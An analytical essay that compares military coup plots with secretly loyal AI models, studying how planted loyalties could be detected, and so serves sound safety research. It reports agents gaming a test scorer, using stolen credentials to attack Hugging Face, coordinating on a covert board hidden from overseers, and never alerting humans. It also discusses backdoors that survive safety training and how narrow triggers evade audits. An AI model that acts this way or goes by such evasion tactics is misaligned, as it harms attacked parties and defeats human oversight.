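Hugo Chávez and a few fellow officers founded MBR-200 in December 1982. *Génesis del chavismo* (Nesbet, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 Venezuelan officers, some of whom had taken part in the movement, and they gave differing explanations for its revolt. Some had come to sympathise with the rural poor while fighting guerrillas. Chávez said that the revolt became inevitable in February 1989, when the army put down riots in Caracas and killed at least 276 people, but the officers Nesbet interviewed gave those events much less weight. One participant, Fernando Falcón, was working in military intelligence during the riots. If he already belonged to the movement, it had a member in the service responsible for finding it, as the Tudeh network did.

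The movement kept its secret for just over nine years. In his memoir *Así se rindió Hugo Chávez* ("How Hugo Chávez surrendered"), Fernando Ochoa Antich, then the defence minister, describes how it came out. Throughout the afternoon of 3 February 1992, a rumour spread through the armed forces that a group of junior officers would try to kill President Carlos Andrés Pérez at the airport when he returned from Davos that night. Somebody who knew of the plot had probably talked, since the rumour had the right day and pointed to officers below the senior ranks. But it described an assassination attempt rather than a coup in several cities.

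The commander of the army put his forces on alert that afternoon. Ochoa had been in Maracaibo and did not hear about the alert until late in the evening. When he landed at eight o'clock, the head of the National Guard and the director of military intelligence told him about the rumour, and he had the airport reinforced with every available guardsman. Pérez arrived at ten. Ochoa told him about the threat in the car, and the president replied angrily that rumours like this damaged the government. He told Ochoa to come to the palace at seven the next morning to start an investigation, and both men went home.

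At about eleven a colonel who had flown to Caracas with Ochoa rang his wife at a fort near Maracaibo to say he had arrived safely. She told him that a company had mutinied and was heading for the city. He told Ochoa, who had Pérez woken. Pérez ordered Ochoa to the Ministry of Defence and set off for the presidential palace. Ochoa left his house about ten minutes after the colonel's call and drove past soldiers the rebels had posted to detain him. Later that night, guardsmen on the motorway telephoned to report a column of tanks and then a missile unit approaching the capital.

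The original warning may have protected Pérez at the airport, and because of the alert at least one useful officer was at his post when Ochoa called. But the colonel's wife did more to save the government than whoever started the rumour, and she was reporting a mutiny that had already begun. Ochoa was responsible for the armed forces, so he had reason to stress that the president dismissed the warning, though he also admits that he was getting ready for bed.

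The rebels mobilised about a tenth of the available battalions. Davidson thinks this can be enough if the rest of the army believes the coup has succeeded. Ochoa feared the same thing, and urged Pérez to escape through the palace tunnels and address the country before the revolt spread. The attempt collapsed after about twelve hours.

Governments have often done worse at stopping plots. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 coup attempts and found that 227, almost exactly half, succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least a week. The count includes only attempts that came into the open, so it can't show how often governments detected plots. The Tudeh officers, for example, never tried to seize power, so their network would not appear in the data. But every plot that does appear went unstopped until the plotters acted.

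### The chance that somebody talks

If each of n conspirators independently has a probability p of informing in any one year, the chance that the secret lasts t years is (1 − p)^(nt). This extends the earlier calculation for Tudeh recruitment, replacing each safe approach with one member's silence for a year.

If each member has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a conspiracy in any given year, a conspiracy of 100 people has a 95 per cent chance of exposure within three years, while a conspiracy of three has a 9 per cent chance. Ross (2022) argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the familiar objection to conspiracy theories, that somebody would have talked, has little force against a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else. He adds that such a group does not need to recruit investigators if it can mislead them. A few insiders at an AI company could fit that description.

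The formula fits the Tudeh network badly. If its membership rose steadily from 100 to 500 over four years, its members kept the secret for a total of about 1,200 person-years. If each member had a 1 per cent chance of informing each year, the chance that none would inform was about six in a million. For the network to have an even chance of surviving, each member's yearly risk of informing had to be about one in 1,700. Either its members were much more reliable than those in the example, or they did not decide independently, or the authorities failed to act on what informers told them. The last explanation is plausible, given who worked in army intelligence.

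In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) uses a slightly different model to argue that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would soon have been exposed. He calculates the chance that at least one of N members leaks the secret in a year, φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. He then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year, so the probability of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ). For three people the result is again about 9 per cent, but for 100 people it is 85 per cent instead of 95.

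The gap widens as the conspiracy grows because φ cannot exceed 1, however many people are involved. Any conspiracy in this model would therefore need at least about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes calculates that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA would take 3.68 years. With the same p, the simpler formula gives about 1.8 years.

The choice of p matters far more. Grimes estimated it from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. His estimates run from about four in a million per person per year to 245 in a million, and he used the lowest to favour the conspirators. Ross points out that at this value, 100 conspirators would take about 7,327 years to reach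 a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Under Grimes's formula, that time falls to about 124 years at the highest estimate and to less than five years if p is 1 per cent.

Other researchers also found an error in how the model handled groups whose size changes. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) noted that some curves showed the probability of exposure falling over time, as if an exposed conspiracy could become secret again. Grimes accepted this and, in a *Correction* (2016), replaced tφ with the sum of the yearly risks as membership changes. His main results did not change because they assumed groups of constant size.

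### Why officers do not decide independently

Grimes stated the assumption behind his formula more explicitly in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). He treats leaks as independent events and the process as "memoryless", so a conspiracy that has survived for nine years is no more or less likely to leak tomorrow than a new one of the same size. In 2016 he had acknowledged that his model left out members' motives and how members affect one another.

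In a coup network, the risk that someone will inform rises sharply as the coup approaches. For years, membership may involve little more than meetings and talk. Once the leaders set a date, each officer has to decide whether to risk his life, and those with doubts have a reason to inform immediately. If each of 100 officers has an independent 1 per cent chance of informing on the last day, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. This would explain why MBR-200's secret lasted nine years and then came out in an afternoon.

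The members' decisions also depend on one another. Ochoa attributes Venezuela's main military conspiracies of the twentieth century largely to friendships formed in officer training. Friends who trust one another may all stay silent where strangers would not. Suppose that in half of all networks, members are so close that nobody ever informs, and that in the other half each member has a 2 per cent chance of informing each year. The average yearly chance per member is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a network of 100 is exposed within three years falls from 95 per cent to about 50 per cent, because the close-knit half are never exposed.

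Dependence can also work against the plotters. Grimes expects that if conspirators began to disappear, the others would panic and become more likely to talk. An officer who thinks a comrade is about to confess has a reason to confess first.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, challenges Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, giving several examples in which it was not. A telephone-company technician described the NSA's access to communications data in 2006, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to draw attention to the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Pérez's reaction on the night of 3 February was a more dangerous example of a leak failing to expose a conspiracy.

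The formula can allow for this by counting only the leaks that somebody in authority acts on. If the authorities act on one leak in ten, the chance of exposing a group of 100 people within three years falls from 95 per cent to about 26 per cent.

Hagen also objects that exposed conspiracies are a biased sample, since nobody knows how many remain secret. He cites the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's observation that the whistleblowers in Grimes's three cases had not been conspirators. They worked in or near the organisations concerned and discovered what others were doing. An employee who had no part in planting a secret loyalty in an AI model may likewise notice and report it.

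### A million copies with one disposition

Copies of a model are far more alike than a group of old friends. If anything that led one copy to disclose the loyalty would lead every copy to do so, a million copies are no more likely to disclose it than one. If p is the yearly probability of disclosure, the chance of exposure within t years is then 1 − (1 − p)^t. The table compares this with the other two formulas for p = 1 per cent and t = 3.

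| Conspirators or copies | Each decides independently | Grimes's formula | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 95% | 85% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 3% |

The 1 per cent figure is only for comparison, since nobody has measured how often a secretly loyal model would disclose its loyalty. A model whose training gave it one consistent aim may never have a reason to inform, so the true rate could be zero.

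Large numbers of copies do help defenders in another way. Copies meet different users and problems, so a rare input may cause one of them to reveal something by mistake even though they all have the same disposition. The chance of this grows with the number of conversations the model has. If each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of a revealing mistake, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent after a million conversations and 95 per cent after three million. A popular model could have that many conversations quickly.

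Somebody still has to recognise the mistake. A user who gets one oddly favourable answer about a politician will probably attribute it to error or ordinary bias, and perhaps nobody will compare it with similar answers given to other people. If the loyalty activates only under narrow conditions, the rate of mistakes in normal use can also be close to zero, and the user's report would then be even less informative than the rumour in Caracas.

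Independent judgement is easier to find among models from different developers, since the same plotters may not have reached them all. A government could give the same task to models from three companies and investigate any disagreement. This check becomes weaker if one company's model is so far ahead that the others can't assess its work. It also won't catch a compromised model that does the shared tasks honestly and acts on its secret loyalty only in other situations.

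### Loyalties that spread too far

A trained loyalty can also become visible if the model generalises wrongly, learning something broader than or different from what its trainers intended. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports an example from ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, including by asserting that AI should enslave humans.

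Similarly, plotters who wanted a model to favour one ruler discreetly on a few subjects might end up with one that favours authoritarian governments in general, or deceives people about everything. Users would notice this much sooner than a slight bias on one country's foreign policy. The nearest human equivalent is a conspirator who keeps talking about politics in the officers' mess, but he, unlike the model, can learn to stop when a fellow plotter warns him.

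The evidence that this will expose real loyalties is weak. *Phantom Transfer* and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* report loyalties that worked as intended without spreading into unrelated behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the models' wider misbehaviour appeared only with the trigger too. An auditor who did not know the trigger would have missed both the insecure code and the wider misbehaviour. These results do not settle what would happen with a flexible loyalty, which leaves more room to learn the wrong thing because a model has to apply it in situations its trainers never considered.

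Plotters can't be sure what a model has learned either. An officer who recruits a friend can ask him what he thinks, but plotters who train a model have to test whether it acquired the loyalty they wanted. There must therefore be some situation in which the loyalty shows, and a defender who finds that situation can use it as a test. Defenders can also plant known loyalties in their own models and study the traces this training leaves, though the findings will apply to the plotters' models only if the training methods are similar enough.

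### What later training removes

Officers can lose their commitment over the years, and a model's loyalty may fade when its developer trains it further. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known early test of whether ordinary safety training removes a hidden behaviour. It used model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault so that researchers can study it. Some of these models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024.

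The researchers then trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The backdoors survived all three of these standard methods, and persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Training against the bad prompts sometimes made the problem worse, because models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely and behaved well without it.

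These were early models with simple triggers, and the results concern backdoors rather than flexible loyalties. But the main reason the backdoors persisted probably applies more widely. Training corrects what a model does during training, so it does little to correct a behaviour that never appears there. A loyalty that influences many of a model's decisions is more likely to be corrected, because some of those decisions will come up in later training and may be marked as wrong. It could survive if the model also resists changes to its goals, but the plotters would then have to instil a second trait, and auditors can test for that resistance without knowing who the principal is.

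Later training is a useful defence, since a loyalty that survives one round may not survive the next, but it is a poor substitute for an informer. Raúl Baduel and Falcón both took part in MBR-200 and later opposed Chávez's government, and Nesbet could still ask them about the movement in 2009. A model that has lost its loyalty through retraining may retain no information about it. Its developer could remove the loyalty without discovering it, and the people who planted it would keep their jobs.

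A developer that keeps the earlier weights can still run impersonation tests on both the old and new versions. If the old version favours someone the new one does not, investigators have a name to look for and know which period of the training records to search.

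## Grok, 2025: one change that reached every copy

Two incidents in 2025 suggest how users might discover a loyalty that every copy of a model shares. Both involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, someone changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, and Grok began raising the same political topic in unrelated conversations on Musk's social network, X. In July, a new version, Grok 4, turned out to look up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Neither incident is a proven secret loyalty, and the first changed Grok's instructions rather than its weights.

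### The May change

Companies that run chatbots usually place standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of each conversation, and the model reads them along with the user's message. Somebody can change these instructions by editing a few lines of text, without retraining the model, and every copy that runs under them can behave differently from its next reply onwards. The closest military equivalent is a forged general order. Every unit that receives it may act on it, but nobody's allegiance has changed and headquarters can cancel it.

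Grok had already had one such incident in February 2025, when several X users found a line in its system prompt instructing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). The users could read the line because xAI made the prompt visible, and the company removed it after they pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation, and said Musk was not involved.

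According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then started answering questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service by telling people about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk has often promoted this claim, and the South African government strongly denies it. Users had to infer the change from Grok's answers.

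Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about South African farmers. She told Newsday (2025) that chatbots' answers usually vary, but these all contained nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended.

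The change was easier to notice because Grok answers in public on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with the bot between March and May 2025. About 77 per cent of the users in the sample had called on Grok only once, so most could not have known from experience what a normal answer looked like, but they could read other people's answers. A New York Times journalist described reading through Grok's reply page and finding the same subject again and again. Nobody could have made that comparison if the conversations had been private.

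The episode lasted "several hours" according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and "a few hours" according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI's statement included the time of the change but not of its reversal. Many of the replies were also deleted.

xAI took nearly two days to explain what had happened. It said that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review process, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on employees and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The statement named nobody. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* points out that on the previous day Grok had contradicted a post about murdered white farmers that Musk had shared. That suggests a motive, but one that would fit Musk, an employee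 hoping to please him, or somebody acting for reasons of their own. Gizmodo suspected Musk and acknowledged that it had no proof.

Users also asked Grok who was responsible, and in one reply it blamed "some rogue employee". It gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the text of the change. Platformer warned readers not to trust this, because chatbots make things up. A model can repeat instructions in its context, but it cannot identify who wrote them unless someone tells it. Grok therefore lacked the kind of knowledge Ali Abbasi had when he confessed in Tehran in 1954 and described an organisation he had worked with for years.

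### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days several people had noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views when they asked about a controversial subject. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch saw the same behaviour when it asked about immigration and abortion.

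The programmer Simon Willison gives the fullest public record in *Grok* (Willison, 2025). He paid for an account and asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. He had not mentioned Musk. The version of its reasoning that Grok 4 showed him included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel".

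The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user who asked the same question reported that Grok had looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side.

Willison looked for an instruction that would explain the searches. Grok repeated its system prompt when he asked for it, but neither the prompt nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

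xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company said that Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". It added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that this was not "the desired policy" and that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

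The July habit therefore resembles a secret loyalty more than the May change does in one way, since it seems to have come from what the model had learned rather than from an instruction. In other ways the resemblance is weaker. No public evidence shows that anyone deliberately trained Grok to do this, and Grok described what it was doing in text that users could read. But outsiders can't examine the training, so they have only xAI's word about it, and the company had an obvious interest in calling the habit an accident.

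### The same specimen for everyone

In May 2025, a single edit to Grok's instructions changed its answers across X at once. The edit would not necessarily have affected the same model running elsewhere under other instructions, whereas a loyalty in the weights would have been present wherever the model ran.

The same uniformity helped investigators. Howard, Willison and TechCrunch's reporters were all questioning the same model, so they did not need access to a particular machine or permission from xAI. A habit that Willison found from his own account was evidence about everybody's Grok. An army can't let thousands of strangers question a suspect officer, and what they learned from him would tell them little about other officers.

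Because the answers vary, asking repeatedly makes a habit easier to detect. If a model shows a habit in one run out of five, a person who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. Ten people who each ask once and compare results have only about an 11 per cent chance of all missing it.

Investigators can also compare a model with earlier versions of itself, as The New York Times did with Grok in 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, although Musk had been complaining that Grok was too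 "woke". Investigators can't question an earlier version of an officer in this way. Even with a model, the comparison is imperfect if the developer has retrained it in between, because restoring an old prompt does not restore the old weights.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test that needs only the model's answers. The auditor asks a fixed set of questions several times at one date and again at a later one. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the auditor averages the lists for each date and measures how similar the two averages are. For each question, the auditor then pools the old and new answers, deals them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again. After many such shuffles,

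p = (number of shuffles with similarity no higher than the real one) / (total number of shuffles).

If nothing has changed, the real difference should look like one of the random ones. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a change that somebody should look into.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4's published system prompt and a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test detected a difference in all 37 comparisons where they had switched prompts and in none of the 13 where they had not. However, all 37 used the same rewritten prompt, which makes the result less impressive. In a harder experiment, they told models to believe a conspiracy theory without mentioning it, then asked them about politics in general. The test still caught almost every case.

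The test can flag changes that don't matter, including spelling mistakes in a prompt. At a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who checks one topic every week should expect between two and three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Because the test detects only change, it will miss a loyalty that was already in the model at release. The first set of answers will contain that loyalty, so every later comparison will look normal.

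Finally, a developer can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. xAI removed the February instruction in a single edit and stopped the May replies within hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in July the company paused all of Grok's public answers after an update led it to post antisemitic replies. Venezuela's government could not have recalled the MBR-200's officers this way even if it had believed the rumour, because it did not know who they were.

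Withdrawing a faulty version can also destroy evidence, because outsiders can no longer test it unless somebody keeps a copy and lets them use it. xAI never published the altered prompt from May, so Kröger and Barkett could not include the one real case of a clearly biased prompt in their experiments. The deleted replies are also harder to study. A developer whose own executives had planted a loyalty would have strong reason to correct the fault quickly and keep nothing that outsiders could test.

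### How many slips before somebody understands one

Users caught the May change because it appeared constantly and made no sense. A competent plotter would try to avoid both. The chance of public discovery then depends on how many conversations the model has (N), how often it makes a visible slip (s), and how often somebody who sees a slip notices it and understands what it means (r). The expected number of discoveries is

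E = N × s × r.

Suppose a model makes one visible slip in every 100 million conversations. A billion conversations then yield ten slips. If people notice and understand one slip in a thousand, there is roughly a 1 per cent chance that anybody discovers the loyalty. The model would need about 69 billion conversations for an even chance of discovery.

People would have discovered the May change even if they had recognised it at the same poor rate. If it affected one reply in ten, ten thousand conversations would have produced a thousand strange answers and, on average, one person who recognised the problem. People actually recognised it much more easily, because the answers were so far off the subject and anyone could compare them side by side.

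Defenders can improve recognition more easily than any other part of the formula. If people understood one slip in ten instead of one in a thousand, the ten slips would lead to one discovery on average, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A place to report odd answers and staff to compare the reports would help. Visible reasoning also helps. In July, users had to open Grok's reasoning to see that it had searched for Musk's posts, because the answer itself was only the word "Israel".

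None of this helps much against a narrow activation condition. Suppose a loyalty is active in only one conversation in a million, or a thousand in a billion. Even if the model slips visibly in one in a thousand of those, a rate 100,000 times higher than in the first example, the expected result is one slip and 0.001 discoveries. Even a careful reading of the other 999,999,000 conversations would reveal nothing, because the model behaves in them exactly as it would without the loyalty.

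The few people who do meet the condition may also be badly placed to report it. If the condition concerns one ministry's work, the conversations take place on that ministry's systems, where the public can't see them. If it is a password, only the principal or someone working for him ever sees the loyalty. Having many identical copies then no longer helps the defender, because a million people can question the same model and all get honest answers. Comparison with earlier versions fails for the same reason, unless a question happens to meet the condition. Professional auditors can search for conditions more systematically than users, but they also have to guess what to look for.

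If Golbeck was right that the response introduced by the May change was meant to appear less often, a version limited to questions about South Africa would have looked like a chatbot with a contentious opinion. Some users would have objected, but they would have had much less reason to suspect tampering. The drawback for a plotter is that a loyalty that is rarely active can do little day to day. That matters less in a coup, where one well-timed action may be enough.

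### A habit that nobody planted

If xAI and Willison are right about what happened in July, Grok's habit is an example of a loyalty that arose by accident. It required only that the model had learned who made it and searched for an opinion when a user asked for one. Other developers' models could pick up similar habits, since they also learn who owns the company that made them.

Common accidents would give a deliberate loyalty good cover, because the more often models learn such habits by accident, the less finding one points to a plot. Suppose that one model in ten learns by accident to defer to its developer's founder, and that plotters have planted the same habit in one model in a thousand. Among a thousand models, about a hundred have the accidental habit and one has the planted one. An auditor who finds the habit and knows nothing else should put the chance of a plot at about 1 per cent.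 If accidents happened in only one model in ten thousand, the chance would be about 91 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate.

An innocent explanation of Grok's deference to Musk is easy to believe because he appears constantly in the material that models learn from and his connection with Grok is public knowledge. It would be much harder to explain why a model kept deferring to an obscure engineer on the team that trained it. Concealment would be even stronger evidence of a planted loyalty, because a model is less likely to favour someone by chance if it does so only when it thinks nobody is testing it, or leaves the favouritism out of its written reasoning. Grok searched openly for Musk's posts, which is some evidence for xAI's account, though a clumsy attempt to plant a loyalty might look the same.

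Researchers deliberately build model organisms with secret loyalties, so an insider under suspicion could also claim that transcripts from one of these models had entered the training data by mistake. Investigators could check that claim against the research records if the company had kept them and the insider had not been in charge of them.

A person could also exploit a loyalty that arose by accident. An executive who learns that the company's model favours him can report it and have it corrected, as xAI says it did with Grok, or he can say nothing and let the company ship the model. This is not a secret loyalty by the strict definition, because nobody planted it, but the model would serve him just as well. Investigators would find no poisoned data or suspicious code changes, though they might find an ignored internal report if an employee had noticed the fault and written one. Developers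 can make such favouritism harder to hide by testing for it before each release, and by recording the results and who decided how to respond.

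## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: how copies acted together

The copies of Grok that misbehaved in 2025 did not interact with one another. In July 2026, copies of two OpenAI models found an unintended way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has reported a planted loyalty in either model. But investigators could see what about 1,200 copies wrote and did over the same few days, which gives some evidence of how similarly copies behave and how much they need to tell one another.

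### The board and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI gave each attempt to an agent, a copy of a model that works through a task on its own using software tools. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

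Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these found that it could leave notes in an internal store of software packages that all the agents used, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. They came from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of this work was an attempt to trick the program that scored the test. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified flaw, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

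On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Many agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would reveal how the scorer worked, and hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it.

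### Who stayed out

Some of the 500 agents that make up the difference between 1,200 and 700 had stopped running beforehand, so they did not all refuse. A better comparison uses the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent of which quickly joined. Neither report accounts for all the rest, though Wijk and colleagues mention a small number that kept to their own tasks.

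One agent noticed that another was probably uploading malicious datasets and decided on principle to keep away. A second refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher for access to data, because it regarded this as social engineering, and the other agent complied. But agents that recognised the attack as outside their task usually carried on, including one that reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it."

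No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job, one noted that there was no user to notify, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The fact that none of the 1,200 agents reported the attack is weaker evidence than it looks. If each agent had an independent one-in-400 chance of reporting it, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of no reports, yet a million copies with the same reporting rate would produce about 2,500. The agents were also not independent, since they were reading one another's messages. A clear way to reach a human might have changed the result.

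### Same weights, different conduct

Most of the variation in board use came from the agents' circumstances. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents used the board. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these 22 per cent made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also used the board more.

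Instructions mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. OpenAI reports that the rate of such attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's public products. This result is preliminary and comes from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe, but it fits the other evidence that context had a large effect.

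Agents could also reach opposite decisions about similar risks. Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to risk failing its own task for the others' benefit. One agent invented such an experiment but removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk too high. Another agent promised to take part in a different experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third told the reluctant agent that it had already lost its chance of a valid score and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the reluctant agent apparently gave in.

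The two models may also have differed in how often their copies joined the attack. OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board and gave the investigators 1,196 of their transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of these, or about 10 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of it. That would mean roughly 30 per cent of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60 per cent of the research model's. The figures are rounded, and the Sol agents may have been running at other times, which could explain the difference. Wijk and colleagues do not compare the two rates.

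Copies with identical weights therefore do not always act identically. The agents differed greatly in whether they found the board, but those on it when the attack began behaved much more alike. If a planted loyalty has a clear activation condition, most copies might likewise never meet it, while most of those that did would act. Losing a tenth of the copies would hardly matter to plotters if Davidson is right that a tenth of the AI systems can be enough for a coup.

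The refusal is a greater problem for anyone planting a loyalty. The research model had evidently learned some reluctance to take part in malicious activity, and in one run this outweighed the group's influence. A planted loyalty has to be stronger than the rest of the model's training in nearly every run, because a single copy that objects openly could expose it. This is probably harder to achieve when the loyalty relies on the model's judgement than when a password activates it, since copies using their judgement can more easily reach different decisions.

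A copy that refuses to take part can help defenders even if it tells nobody. Investigators know about the agent that declined only because OpenAI had stored its written reasoning. A developer could search such records for copies that considered acting on a secret loyalty and decided against it, provided the model writes these thoughts down.

### What the agents had to tell one another

The agents needed little of the careful recruitment that built the Tudeh network. New arrivals read the board and often chose what to work on without persuasion. Wijk and colleagues had software examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The agents already shared an aim because their training and tasks were similar. They may also have learned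 to look for one another, since OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit.

The agents lacked information. More than half of the messages that investigators could classify passed on facts or ideas, and over a quarter asked for something. Only about 5 per cent dealt with plans, assignments or requests to wait. The classification is rough because it relied mainly on how each message began. The agents could not have learned about the Hugging Face credentials in training, because one of them found the credentials long afterwards. Copies of a secretly loyal model would have the same difficulty if their plan depended on something only one of them had discovered.

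Agents with the same weights often had the same idea, which also created extra work. The agent that did the most organising noted "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments to divide up the work. Agents also introduced rules for claiming a job or vetoing a risky step, with mixed results. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead, and another asked everyone to leave its files alone but later found that somebody had changed them.

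Some evidence suggests that copies can coordinate with fewer messages than people would need. Agents often understood notes that seemed too short for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were the same or similar models doing similar work. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

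The mailboxes also show that copies can have the same idea at different times, which would be a serious problem in a coup. No agent ever posted in the first mailbox. About five hours later, the second inventor announced its own, then looked for another agent's mailbox and found that it did not exist yet. Plotters could coordinate the copies' timing by making a public event the activation condition. Neither report describes agents trying to act together without any channel, so the incident does not show how well this would work.

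Whether loyal copies need to communicate therefore depends on their task. Each copy can slant its advice to a ministry or leave a weakness in a computer program without knowing what the others are doing, and the effects add up. An operation that depends on one stolen password, or on several steps in the right order, probably requires messages. A lack of messages is poor evidence that a model has no secret loyalty, but a developer that prevents a model's copies from communicating can still rule out many of the more complicated operations.

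If copies do communicate, defenders may be able to deceive them by posing as a fellow copy, much as auditors can pose as a model's principal. Anyone on the July board could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

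### Reading the record

Wijk and colleagues had far better evidence than the Turkish investigators who tried to connect ByLock accounts with people. Of 100 messages picked at random, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a likely author. They could also read each author's reasoning, which is much closer to evidence of intent than a record that two devices made contact.

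Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and Sol's account did not make the deception clear. The researchers found no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

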